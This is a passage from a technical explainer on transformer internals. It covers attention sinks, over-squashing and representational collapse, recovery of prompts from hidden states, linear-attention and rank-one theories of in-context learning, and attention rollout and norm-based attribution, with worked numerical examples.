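A simpler explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that head. The first token is a convenient place to put the unneeded weight because every position can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier papers that described this as "null attention" or a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. The induction heads that attend to the first token when they find no match are an example.

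Most of the evidence fits both explanations. A larger model may have more specialised heads that are idle on any given token, and in a longer text an idle head without a sink would copy from more irrelevant tokens. The two explanations would differ if a head attended to the sink to limit mixing even when it had something useful to copy, but these experiments don't test for that. Other work traces sinks to unusually large activations or to particular directions in the queries and keys, which explains how heads form them but not what they are for.

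### Counting the routes from each token

Content can also be lost through over-squashing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) explains this with an idea from graph neural networks, which pass content along the links between points in a graph. Repeated mixing over many layers makes all the points alike, whereas over-squashing occurs when the layout of the links forces content from many points through a few points. If a single link joins two dense groups, for example, everything one group sends to the other has to fit through that link. A full stop that relays a whole sentence would be a similar bottleneck.

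In a causal transformer, everything that affects the next word has to reach the last position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, measured how sensitive the final vector there is to each token's embedding. The 2025 paper on sinks extended their result to several heads:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_n^{L}}{\partial h_i^{0}} \right\rVert \;\leq\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} w^{\ell}(\text{step } \ell)$$

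Each path begins at token *i* and ends at the last position *n*. In each layer, it either stays in place or moves to a later position. The weight *w* of a step is the attention it receives, summed over all heads. Steps that stay in place get an extra amount, which represents the residual connection. *C* is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a change.

With five tokens and three layers, the number of routes from a token to the last position depends strongly on the token's starting position. The table also shows how much each token contributes if every position attends equally to all the tokens available to it and the head copies vectors unchanged.

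| Position | Routes to position 5 | Share without residual connections | Share with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% | 22% |

Without residual connections, the last token contributes almost nothing because its only route is to stay at position 5 in all three layers. Residual connections strengthen this route, so the last token contributes more than any other except the first. The contributions therefore form a U shape, with the middle tokens contributing least.

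Language models often show the same advantage for early and recent tokens when they have to retrieve something from a long prompt. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage of early tokens partly to the many routes their content can take through the layers, and that of recent tokens to a preference learned in training. The table suggests that residual connections could also help recent tokens, although trained heads don't attend equally to every token. Attention is even less equal when there is a sink, because most of the weight then goes to routes that carry almost no content.

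The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the effect a token has by changing where heads attend. An induction head, for example, copies nothing from the earlier occurrence of the current word, but without that occurrence it wouldn't attend to the word that follows. A token can therefore matter more than its routes indicate. A large bound doesn't prove that a token matters, because contributions along different routes can cancel out and *Cᴸ* can be very large (about 3 × 10¹⁴ with *C* = 2 and 48 layers).

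### When two prompts end in nearly the same vector

The 2024 paper also describes representational collapse, in which the final vectors of two different prompts become nearly identical as the prompts get longer. The theorem covers a prompt and a copy that repeats its last token once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, their final vectors get arbitrarily close as the prompts grow. Both prompts end in the same token, so the residual connection at the last position doesn't help distinguish them.

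Suppose a model has to count the ones in a string that starts with a zero, and an attention head averages all the digits. With 10 ones the average is 0.909, and with 11 it is 0.917. With 100 and 101 ones, the averages are 0.9901 and 0.9902. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, has steps of about 0.004 in this range and rounds both to 0.988.

A different representation can avoid this. If the head stored the share of zeros instead, the two numbers would be 0.0099 and 0.0098, which BF16 can separate because its steps are finer near zero. Two prompts therefore become indistinguishable only when the difference between their representations is small compared with the precision of the numbers that store it. If every digit is a one and the model has neither a mask nor position information, the head can't distinguish prompts of different lengths at any precision, because the average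 of identical vectors is the same however many there are.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by comparing the final vectors of two prompts made of repeated 1s, one of which had an extra 1. At a length of about 50, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision. The vectors converged more slowly when the digits varied, and commas after every third digit kept them well apart.

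In the same paper, Gemini 1.5, then Google's leading model, had to name the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero was at the start, or when the prompt hinted that the answer might not be a one. When it had to count or add up ones, its errors grew quickly with length, and it often answered 100, which suggests it was estimating rather than counting.

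These failures were observed in a 2024 model, and current models may not fail at the same lengths. The theorem doesn't give a specific length at which failures begin, and a model that writes and runs a short program can count without relying on a single vector. The experiment also can't separate representational collapse from other possible causes, such as how the tokenizer groups digits or how rarely long strings of ones appear in training texts.

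Long prompts also make it harder for a head to focus. If the scores in a head differ by at most *s*, the largest weight it can give to one of *n* tokens is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}$$

If attention scores differ by at most 10, one token can receive up to 96% of the attention in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 18% in a 100,000-token prompt. The sink paper cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention must spread out once prompts are long enough. A model can delay this by learning larger scores, but fixed weights and a finite vocabulary always limit how large those scores can get.

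### Why different prompts almost never share a vector

Given all this averaging, one might expect many prompts to end in exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. For two prompts *s* and *s′*, they consider the squared distance between the final vectors at the last position as a function of the model's weights *θ*:

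$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

With smooth activation functions such as GELU, *f* is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only isolated roots. One choice of weights for which the prompts give different vectors is enough to show that *f* is not zero everywhere. For example, a head at the last position can attend almost entirely to the first token on which the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the prompts the same vector.

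After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that two prompts collide is still zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that each step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region with volume into a set with zero volume. Because the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

In the two-token example without residual connections, "Music" kept 0.1% of its own vector, so exact arithmetic could still distinguish "Beats Music" from "Beats headphones". The theorem rules out a distance of exactly zero but gives no minimum distance.

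To measure the distances in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.129 in the middle layer, compared with their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. By their count this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

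Most of these prompts were ordinary text, not long strings of one repeated token, so the results don't conflict with the near-collisions in Gemma. The researchers also found no collisions when they repeated the test on models with weights stored in 4 or 8 bits, but they didn't search for the pairs of prompts that are hardest to distinguish when the vectors, rather than the weights, are rounded.

### Recovering the prompt

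If every prompt has its own vector, it should be possible to work backwards from the vector to the prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the prompt one token at a time. It tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces the vector at position 1, keeps that token, then does the same for position 2, and so on. This works because the causal mask makes the vector at each position depend only on the token there and the earlier tokens, which have already been recovered.

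SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. With them, it tries at most about a million candidates to recover a 20-token prompt using GPT-2's vocabulary. With only the last vector, a blind search would face about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Only one of them fits, according to the proof, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to find it to future work.

Given all the vectors, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT is faster because it uses gradients, which show how to change a candidate's embedding to get closer to the target. The algorithm also tolerates noise, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens.

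Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower method on the smallest GPT-2, also using the last-layer vectors at every position. Their algorithm adjusts an artificial embedding until it reproduces the target vector, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts completely, and 97.5% with twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidate tokens.

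Most errors involved common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small inaccuracy in the search leads to the wrong token. Names and technical terms were easier to recover. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which the researchers compared the two methods, so the errors came from the search rather than from missing content. Their algorithm could also detect its mistakes, because a wrong token failed to reproduce the target vector. Both studies conclude that anyone who stores or transmits these vectors should protect them like the original text.

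### Distinct, distinguishable and used

The proof that prompts have distinct vectors assumes real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers store only finitely many. The final vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it holds at most 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible 16-bit vectors, so some prompts must share one. The theorem therefore can't hold for stored vectors at every prompt length that current models accept. Two real documents don't necessarily share a vector, though, because ordinary text is much more predictable than a random sequence of tokens.

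Even when a computer can distinguish two vectors, the difference may not affect the answer. Suppose the model prefers token *a* to token *b*, and *δ* is the change in the normalised final vector when one prompt replaces another. For *b* to overtake *a*, the change must satisfy

$$\lVert \delta\rVert \;\geq\; \frac{\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b}{\lVert u_a - u_b\rVert}$$

where *u*<sub>a</sub> and *u*<sub>b</sub> are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. If the logits differ by 2 and the rows are a distance of 1 apart, any change shorter than 2 leaves the order as it was. Two strings with 100 and 101 ones could have clearly separate vectors, and the model could still give the same count for both.

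Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find some property of the prompt, the information is still there. This is right with exact arithmetic, but it also means that the presence of information is weak evidence that the model uses it. SIPIT can identify a token by running the whole model on thousands of candidates, while the next layer has a single pass and fixed weights. We still need interventions such as activation patching to find out which differences the model uses.

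The prompt also survives outside the last vector. When the model generates another token, heads at the new position can attend to the vectors at all earlier positions. Gemini's better results with a hint are consistent with this, since the final zero was evidently still available somewhere in the network at lengths where the model answered "one" without the hint.

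## Do one-layer and linear theories of in-context learning describe deep models?

A prompt can give a model examples of a task as well as facts. After "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", a language model will usually write 6, although its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context learning. Most of the mathematical theory about it describes transformers with major parts missing.

### Why theorists remove the softmax, the feed-forward layers and the depth

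The usual test problem is linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden weight *w* and contains example pairs (*x*, *y*) with *y* = *wx*. The model has to predict *y* for a new input, the query. In most experiments *x* and *w* are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the idea.

In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the output of one layer is a sum of products of at most three numbers from the prompt, one each from a query, a key and a value. A second layer multiplies three of those outputs, so its products contain up to nine numbers, and by the sixth layer they contain up to 729. The softmax and the feed-forward layers add functions that don't reduce to such products.

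For a single linear layer, researchers can write a formula for the average prediction error over random prompts and find the weights that minimise it. Noci and colleagues used similar simplifications to calculate how residual connections affect rank collapse.

### How a linear attention layer can take a gradient step

Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model to data. It measures the error on the examples, here half the sum of the squared errors, and moves the weight against the slope of that error:

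$$w' = w - \eta\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

The step size *η* sets how far the weight moves. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. With this weight, the prediction for the query 3 is 3. The correct answer is 6, because the true weight is 2.

Starting from a weight of zero, the prediction for a query *x* after one step is

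$$w'x = \eta\sum_i (x_i x)\,y_i$$

This has the form of linear attention. The query is *x*, the keys are the *xᵢ*, and the head adds up the labels *yᵢ*, each weighted by the dot product of its key and the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) turns this match into explicit weight matrices. In its construction, each token holds an input and its label, except the query token, which has a zero in place of the label. The layer updates all the labels at once, and the output layer reverses the sign of the query's entry to give the prediction.

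| | First pair | Second pair | Query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |

After layer 1, each example's token holds only the part of its label that a weight of 1 leaves unexplained. A second layer with the same matrices fits that remainder, which is equivalent to a second gradient step. In this example, each layer halves the distance to 6. The query can't serve as a key or value in this construction, because its entry would then count as another example.

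One linear layer can't output 6 on every such prompt. The best-fitting weight is the sum of the products *xᵢyᵢ* divided by the sum of the squares *xᵢ*², or 10/5 = 2. The layer can compute the 10, but it can't divide by the 5, which also depends on the prompt, so it multiplies by a fixed step size instead. A step size of 0.2 gives the correct weight for this prompt. But for the pairs (10, 20) and (20, 40), which follow the same rule, even a step size of 0.1 gives a weight of 100 instead of 2.

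*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear regression data, a single linear attention layer reaches the global minimum of its training loss when it carries out one step of gradient descent. The original construction had shown only that weights that implement such a step exist.

Training does find weights that implement gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer on random regression problems with ten inputs per example, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step. Averaging the trained weights with weights constructed to perform that step, after correcting for scale, gave the same loss as either set alone. The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, as expected if both use a fixed step size.

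### What changes with more layers and a causal mask

Trained models with several linear layers did better than gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, so that errors shrink at more similar rates in all directions. Matching a five-layer model required separate settings for each layer.

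These models had no causal mask, and adding one changes the algorithm. In the worked example, the first pair can then attend only to itself, so after layer 1 its label is 1.8 instead of 1. The two-layer prediction becomes 4.74 instead of 4.5. In later layers the prediction overshoots 6, reaching 6.73 after seven layers, compared with 5.95 for ordinary gradient descent, and it returns to 6 only slowly. This happens because each example's label changes according to a weight fitted to a different part of the prompt.

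Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, describe another algorithm that works with a mask. Most of the layers transform the inputs so that one gradient step at the end gives nearly the best-fitting answer. In the example, the layers would gradually approximate the division by 5 that a single layer can't perform. "Mesa-optimization" is an optimisation procedure that a model acquires through training.

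### Which softmax layers could linear attention replace?

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* also tested whether the linear theory applies to models with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation. The models learned to predict the next element of a sequence in which each element is a fixed linear function of the previous one, plus noise. The function differs between sequences, so a model has to infer it from the sequence.

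For the linearisation test, the researchers trained a linear attention layer to imitate the recorded outputs of one softmax attention layer. They then replaced the softmax layer with it, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured the loss. When the elements of the sequence had enough dimensions, linear attention could replace any single layer from the second onwards with almost no drop in accuracy. Replacing the first layer reduced accuracy much more.

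The first layer instead copies each element into the vector at the next position, much like the first step of an induction head. This is needed because the construction requires an input and its label to share a token, but in these sequences they are at neighbouring positions. Copying requires a head to give one position nearly all its weight. A softmax head can do this by scaling up its scores, but scaling doesn't help linear attention. If the correct position scores 10 and another scores 9, their weights stay in a ratio of 10 to 9 at any scale.

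In their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues proved that linear attention can copy if the tokens carry suitable position codes. But they couldn't train a two-layer model for this kind of prompt until they gave the first layer a softmax. The trained model then matched one gradient step instead of two, because one of its layers did the copying.

The linearisation test replaced one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that a model would still work if all the later layers were linear. Other results support a similar account of the whole model. Von Oswald and colleagues compared softmax models that had three and seven attention layers with the same number of steps of their algorithm. As the sequences grew longer, the errors of both fell in almost the same way. They had tuned the algorithm for low error, not for resemblance to the transformer, so the agreement doesn't come from fitting one curve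 to the other. But similar errors don't show that the transformer goes through the same steps as the algorithm.

The high-dimensional result also counts against a simpler explanation, in which the model finds the most similar earlier input and copies what followed it. For the query 3 in the worked example, this method would favour the second pair and answer 4. This method's error on the sequence task grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of a fitted linear rule hardly changed.

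All of these sequences were synthetic, and their hidden rule was linear or became linear after a suitable transformation. Training on them therefore favors learning linear regression. A language model must handle translation, classification and many other tasks for which no such rule is available.

### Objections from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt from the claim that language models acquire such weights by learning to predict text. The constructions prove the first claim, but the early experiments don't test the second, because their models were trained only on prompts made of regression examples.

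Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA 7B, an early open language model from Meta. At LLaMA's vector length, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices had far fewer entries near zero. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating all the directions in the residual stream would fill the constructed matrices with non-zero entries without changing what they compute.

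The construction also divides the step size by the number of examples, and Shen and colleagues ask how a model with fixed weights could obtain that number. The model doesn't need it if the error is summed, as in the worked example, but the steps then become too large on long prompts. With single-number inputs and a step size of 0.1, each step increases the error once the squares of the inputs add up to more than 20.

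The order of the examples provides a better test, because gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than those of models fine-tuned on the examples, even when the fine-tuning method processed the examples one after another.

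This rules out ordinary gradient descent on all the examples at once, but not every algorithm built from linear attention, because a stack of masked layers can also depend on the order of the examples. If the second pair in the worked example were (2, 5), the two-layer prediction for the query 3 would be 5.70 with the pairs in their original order and 5.64 with the order reversed. The difference is small, and nobody has shown that it accounts for LLaMA's much less regular behaviour.

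Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA up to eight examples in the prompt, or used the same examples to fine-tune either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. The ten most probable output tokens overlapped much less between the two methods than between two prompts that listed the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 0.36 to 0.49 on four classification tasks. With 512 examples, accuracy rose to 0.65 to 0.75, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

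These results are strong evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on its examples, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues. They are weaker evidence against the construction with linear attention, where the weight that changes is an implicit one, represented in the vectors at the examples' positions, rather than one of the transformer's stored weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the parts of LLaMA where such an implicit model might exist. They also say that their target, an equivalence that holds for every pretrained model and every task, may be too strong.

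Later work partly answers some of these objections. The models in the linearisation test were trained to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models are, rather than on prompts designed as regression problems. They also reproduced a pattern sometimes seen in language models, where errors rise after the first few examples before they fall. The small models pair every element with the next one, so from the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4 they learn the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) but also the false pair (2, 2), which joins the first answer to the second input. This is a specific prediction of the theory, although language models may show the same rise in error for other reasons.

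### A prompt as a change to the feed-forward weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) do not assume that attention is linear, and they derive their central result in one line of algebra. They cite Shen and colleagues but test their account on regression models, not on pretrained language models.

Consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, leaving out residual connections and normalisation for now. Let *a* be the attention output at the query when the query is the whole prompt, and *a* + *d* the output when the examples come before it. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix *W*. Because *aᵀa* = |*a*|²,

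$$W(a+d) = Wa + Wd\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{|a|^2} = \left(W + \frac{W d\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}\right)a$$

The block therefore gives the same output if we delete the examples and add *W d aᵀ*/|*a*|² to *W*. Every column of the added matrix is a multiple of *Wd*, so the matrix has rank one. Other changes to *W* would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. The formula requires only that *a* isn't zero.

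For example, let *W* be the identity matrix, *a* = (2, 0) and *d* = (0, 1). The added matrix has a single non-zero entry:

$$\frac{W d\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With this change, *W* turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), which is *a* + *d*.

With a residual connection, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward layer, so *d* would be missing from the residual stream. Adding *d* to the feed-forward layer's final constant restores it. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to a stack of blocks, with a separate change for each block, and checked it on a ten-layer model trained on linear regression. The block outputs with the examples matched those from the changed model without them to about one part in a million. Because the formula is exact, this agreement shows that rounding errors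 stay small and doesn't test a hypothesis about the model.

### The December 2025 generalisation

In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every position, to later blocks and to standard pre-norm models. Let *f* be the vector that enters the feed-forward layer when the query is alone, and *gᵢ* the vector that enters it at position *i* of the full prompt. The change to the weights is then

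$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^{\top}}{|f|^2}$$

In a pre-norm model, *f* and *gᵢ* are normalised sums of the residual stream and the attention output. Normalisation isn't linear, so the difference between *f* and *gᵢ* is no longer just what attention added. The feed-forward layer's final constant also changes, by the difference between the two sums before normalisation.

For a later block, the formula starts from vectors that earlier blocks have already processed. Deleting the examples at block 5 stops that block's attention from copying anything from them, but the query's vector may already contain content that blocks 1 to 4 took from the examples. The change at block 5 therefore captures only what the examples contribute at that block.

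Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula on five-block regression models and compared the changes for different positions and blocks. The pattern of similarity between positions looked much the same in every block. The changes at the last position, which determine the prediction, showed no consistent relation between blocks. This last result is hard to interpret because neurons in different layers have no common order, so related changes in two blocks could look unrelated when compared entry by entry.

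### Does the rank-one formula explain learning?

The exact weight change in the formula depends on the query. If a prompt taught the model a rule the way training does, one change should help with many new queries. Suppose a second query in the numerical example gives *a* = (0, 2), and the examples again add *d* = (0, 1). The feed-forward layer should now receive (0, 3), but the matrix computed for the first query turns (0, 2) into (0, 2), as if there were no examples. This happens because the formula's change to *W* has no effect on vectors at right angles to the first query's *a*.

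The problem is clearer in the version for all positions. At an earlier position, the formula changes the weights so that the query's vector produces a different token's output. A rank-one change can do this for any two vectors as long as the first isn't zero, whether the second comes from useful examples, random text or another word.

Dherin and colleagues point out that their result also holds for untrained models, for prompts without examples and for recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The formula is just as exact for an untrained model, which doesn't learn from examples, so it can't by itself explain why a trained transformer does.

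They also show that adding the tokens one by one changes *W* in steps that have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of steps can be written this way. For example, if a number goes from 0 to 5 and then to 2, we can describe the two moves as gradient steps of size 1 on the functions −5*w* and 3*w*. The description is informative only if the function being minimised is related to the task. With linear attention and suitable weights, that function is the squared error on the examples, as in the earlier construction.

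For softmax attention, the evidence has to come from experiments. In the regression models, the implicit changes reduced the error about as quickly as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two pointed in similar directions. As the prompt grew, the changes became steadily smaller in a model with attention, but not in one with a recurrent layer. The formula does not imply these results, since it would hold even if the changes were useless.

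Dherin and colleagues came closest to testing for a learned rule when they looked for one fixed change that could replace the examples for many queries. In a one-block regression model, they computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries and fitted a single matrix to approximate them all. When fitted to enough queries, this matrix also gave nearly the right outputs for 100 new ones. Much of the examples' effect on this model is therefore the same across queries, as one would expect from a learned rule. A similar test on a pretrained language model would be much more informative.

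The formula is still useful as a description. It specifies exactly which change to the feed-forward weights would have the same effect as the prompt on one query, and researchers can compare that change with deliberate edits to a model. But it takes *d* as given, while a theory of in-context learning needs to explain why attention produces a *d* that leads to the right answer.

### Restoring a feed-forward layer

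Linear attention alone can fit only linear rules. A feed-forward layer before it can remove this limit by converting each input into new features, on which attention then performs regression. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that attention can take a gradient step on these features just as it can on the raw inputs. They also found that a trained model with both layers closely matched gradient descent on sine curves, which a linear rule cannot fit.

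Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, studied the usual order within a block, in which attention comes first. In their model, linear attention multiplies the query by two averages over the *n* examples:

$$x\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad x\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^2$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, these are 15 and 30. Without a feed-forward layer, the prediction has to be a fixed weighted sum of the two. If the hidden rule is max(0, 2*x*) and the query is −3, the two numbers become −15 and −30, and the weights that gave 3.0 for the query 3 now give −3.0. The correct answer is 0, which a feed-forward neuron can produce by cutting off negative values.

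The main theorem concerns very large models, in which the input dimension, prompt length, number of training prompts and number of neurons all grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, replacing the activation function with a polynomial of limited degree plus random noise leaves the model's average error unchanged. Polynomials are much easier to analyse. In simulations with 80-dimensional inputs, the version with a degree-4 polynomial closely matched the original model, and both clearly outperformed linear attention alone.

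The improvement depends on training. Demir and Doğan report that a feed-forward layer often does no better than the linear model if its first matrix keeps its random starting values. They also trained that matrix with a single gradient step. A larger step helped when the hidden rules of different prompts shared a direction, because the layer could learn to represent it, but not when only the inputs shared one.

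They also mixed training prompts from two sources. Errors fell as a larger share came from the source with more structure in its inputs or hidden rules, and were lower when that source had less noisy labels. An attention-only theory that assumes identical, unstructured training data can't predict these effects.

One experiment used English and German product reviews, and the task was to predict a review's star rating from other rated reviews. The polynomial again matched the transformer. But a separate language model had first turned each review into a vector, so the transformer didn't have to process any text.

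The proof also relies on conditions that Demir and Doğan list as limitations, including assumptions about how the attention outputs vary. The model still has linear attention and only one block, so no layer has to copy labels to their inputs or build on an earlier layer's output.

### How far each theory reaches

| Theory | What it removes | What it predicts correctly | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
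| One linear layer takes one gradient step: von Oswald and colleagues | Softmax, feed-forward layers, normalisation, causal mask and depth | The predictions and weights of trained one-layer linear models | Can't find the best fit for every prompt, and assumes that each input and its label share a token |
| Layers prepare the inputs for a gradient step: *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* | Softmax after the first layer, and natural text | The errors of softmax models with three and seven attention layers on synthetic sequences | Doesn't describe the first layer, which copies, and has no test on language tasks |
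| A prompt acts like fine-tuning, as tested by Shen and colleagues | Softmax, in the original derivation | That more examples usually help | In LLaMA, the two methods differ in their outputs, in accuracy with few examples and in sensitivity to order |
| A prompt acts like a rank-one change to the weights: Dherin and colleagues, Innocenti and Achour | Nothing from the block itself, but it takes the attention output as given | The exact output for each query | Needs a new change for each query and block, and holds equally for models that learn nothing |
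| Linear attention with a feed-forward layer acts like a polynomial: Demir and Doğan | Softmax, depth and ordinary training of all weights together | The gain from a feed-forward layer on non-linear tasks, and the effect of mixing data sources | Can't describe copying or any computation that takes several layers |

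## How faithfully can the flow be traced in a trained model?

Theories of in-context learning simplify the transformer so that researchers can solve its equations. Tools that trace content through a trained transformer also simplify it, because the full network has too many routes to follow. These tools can mislead wherever the parts they leave out affect the result.

### From attention weights to attention rollout

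The simplest such model is a map of one layer's attention weights. It might show that "by" gives "Music" a weight of 0.6 in layer 20. But the vector at "Music" in that layer also contains content from "Beats", and the map doesn't show how much of what "by" receives comes from each word.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to follow the weights back to the input tokens. Let *W*ˡ hold the attention weights of layer *ℓ*, averaged over its heads, and let *I* stand for the residual connection. Then

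$$A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 W^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R^{\ell} = A^{\ell} R^{\ell-1}, \qquad R^{0} = I$$

Rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a token to a later vector, then adds the products for all the routes. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *R*ᴸ is token *j*'s share in the final vector at position *i*. The two-token example with residual connections used this calculation, and "Music" kept 5.6% of its own vector after ten layers. For a trained model, rollout assumes that heads copy vectors unchanged and that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. It leaves out the feed-forward layers.

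Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass from a token to a later vector. If a route has weights of 0.5 and 0.4, rollout multiplies them to get 0.2, while attention flow allows 0.4, the capacity of the narrower pipe. Attention flow takes far longer than rollout to compute on long prompts.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the raw attention weights was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. In layer 3, the correlations were −0.11 for raw weights, 0.51 for rollout and 0.70 for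 attention flow. But on a second model, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, all three methods correlated weakly with a gradient-based measure of importance, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that the original evaluation had no benchmark with relevance scores independent of the network being studied.

None of these models had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that a mask biases both methods towards early tokens, as in the earlier example with five tokens. Attention sinks make the bias worse. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, a July 2026 paper that derives new scores from rollout, therefore treats the method only as a description of how attention could spread influence between inputs, and makes no claim about how the vectors themselves evolve.

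### Multiplying the weights by the vectors

A head's contribution to the residual stream depends on both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.008, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2. The first token would look four times as important as the second on an attention map, although its contribution is 25 times smaller.

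Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole contribution:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert$$

They applied this to BERT, which reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. The vectors that these weights multiply were short, so the tokens contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, while for ordinary words it was only −0.06. The vectors also tended to be shorter for common words than for rare ones, a pattern hardly visible in the attention weights.

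This corrects the attention map but leaves out the residual connection, which rollout at least approximates. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included both the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it in BERT. Normalisation is no obstacle here. If *y* is the sum of several contributions *y*ⱼ, then

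$$\mathrm{Norm}(y) = \sum_j \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - \mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} + \beta$$

This holds exactly because *σ*(*y*) comes from the complete vector. It doesn't give the effect of removing one contribution, because *σ* would then change.

They then measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions, using what they call the mixing ratio. This is the length of the combined contribution from other positions, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the position's contribution to itself. For the two measurements based on weights, the ratio uses weights instead of lengths. The averages below cover all tokens and layers of BERT-base and the similar RoBERTa-base.

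| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Contributions of the attention heads | 85.2% | 84.4% |
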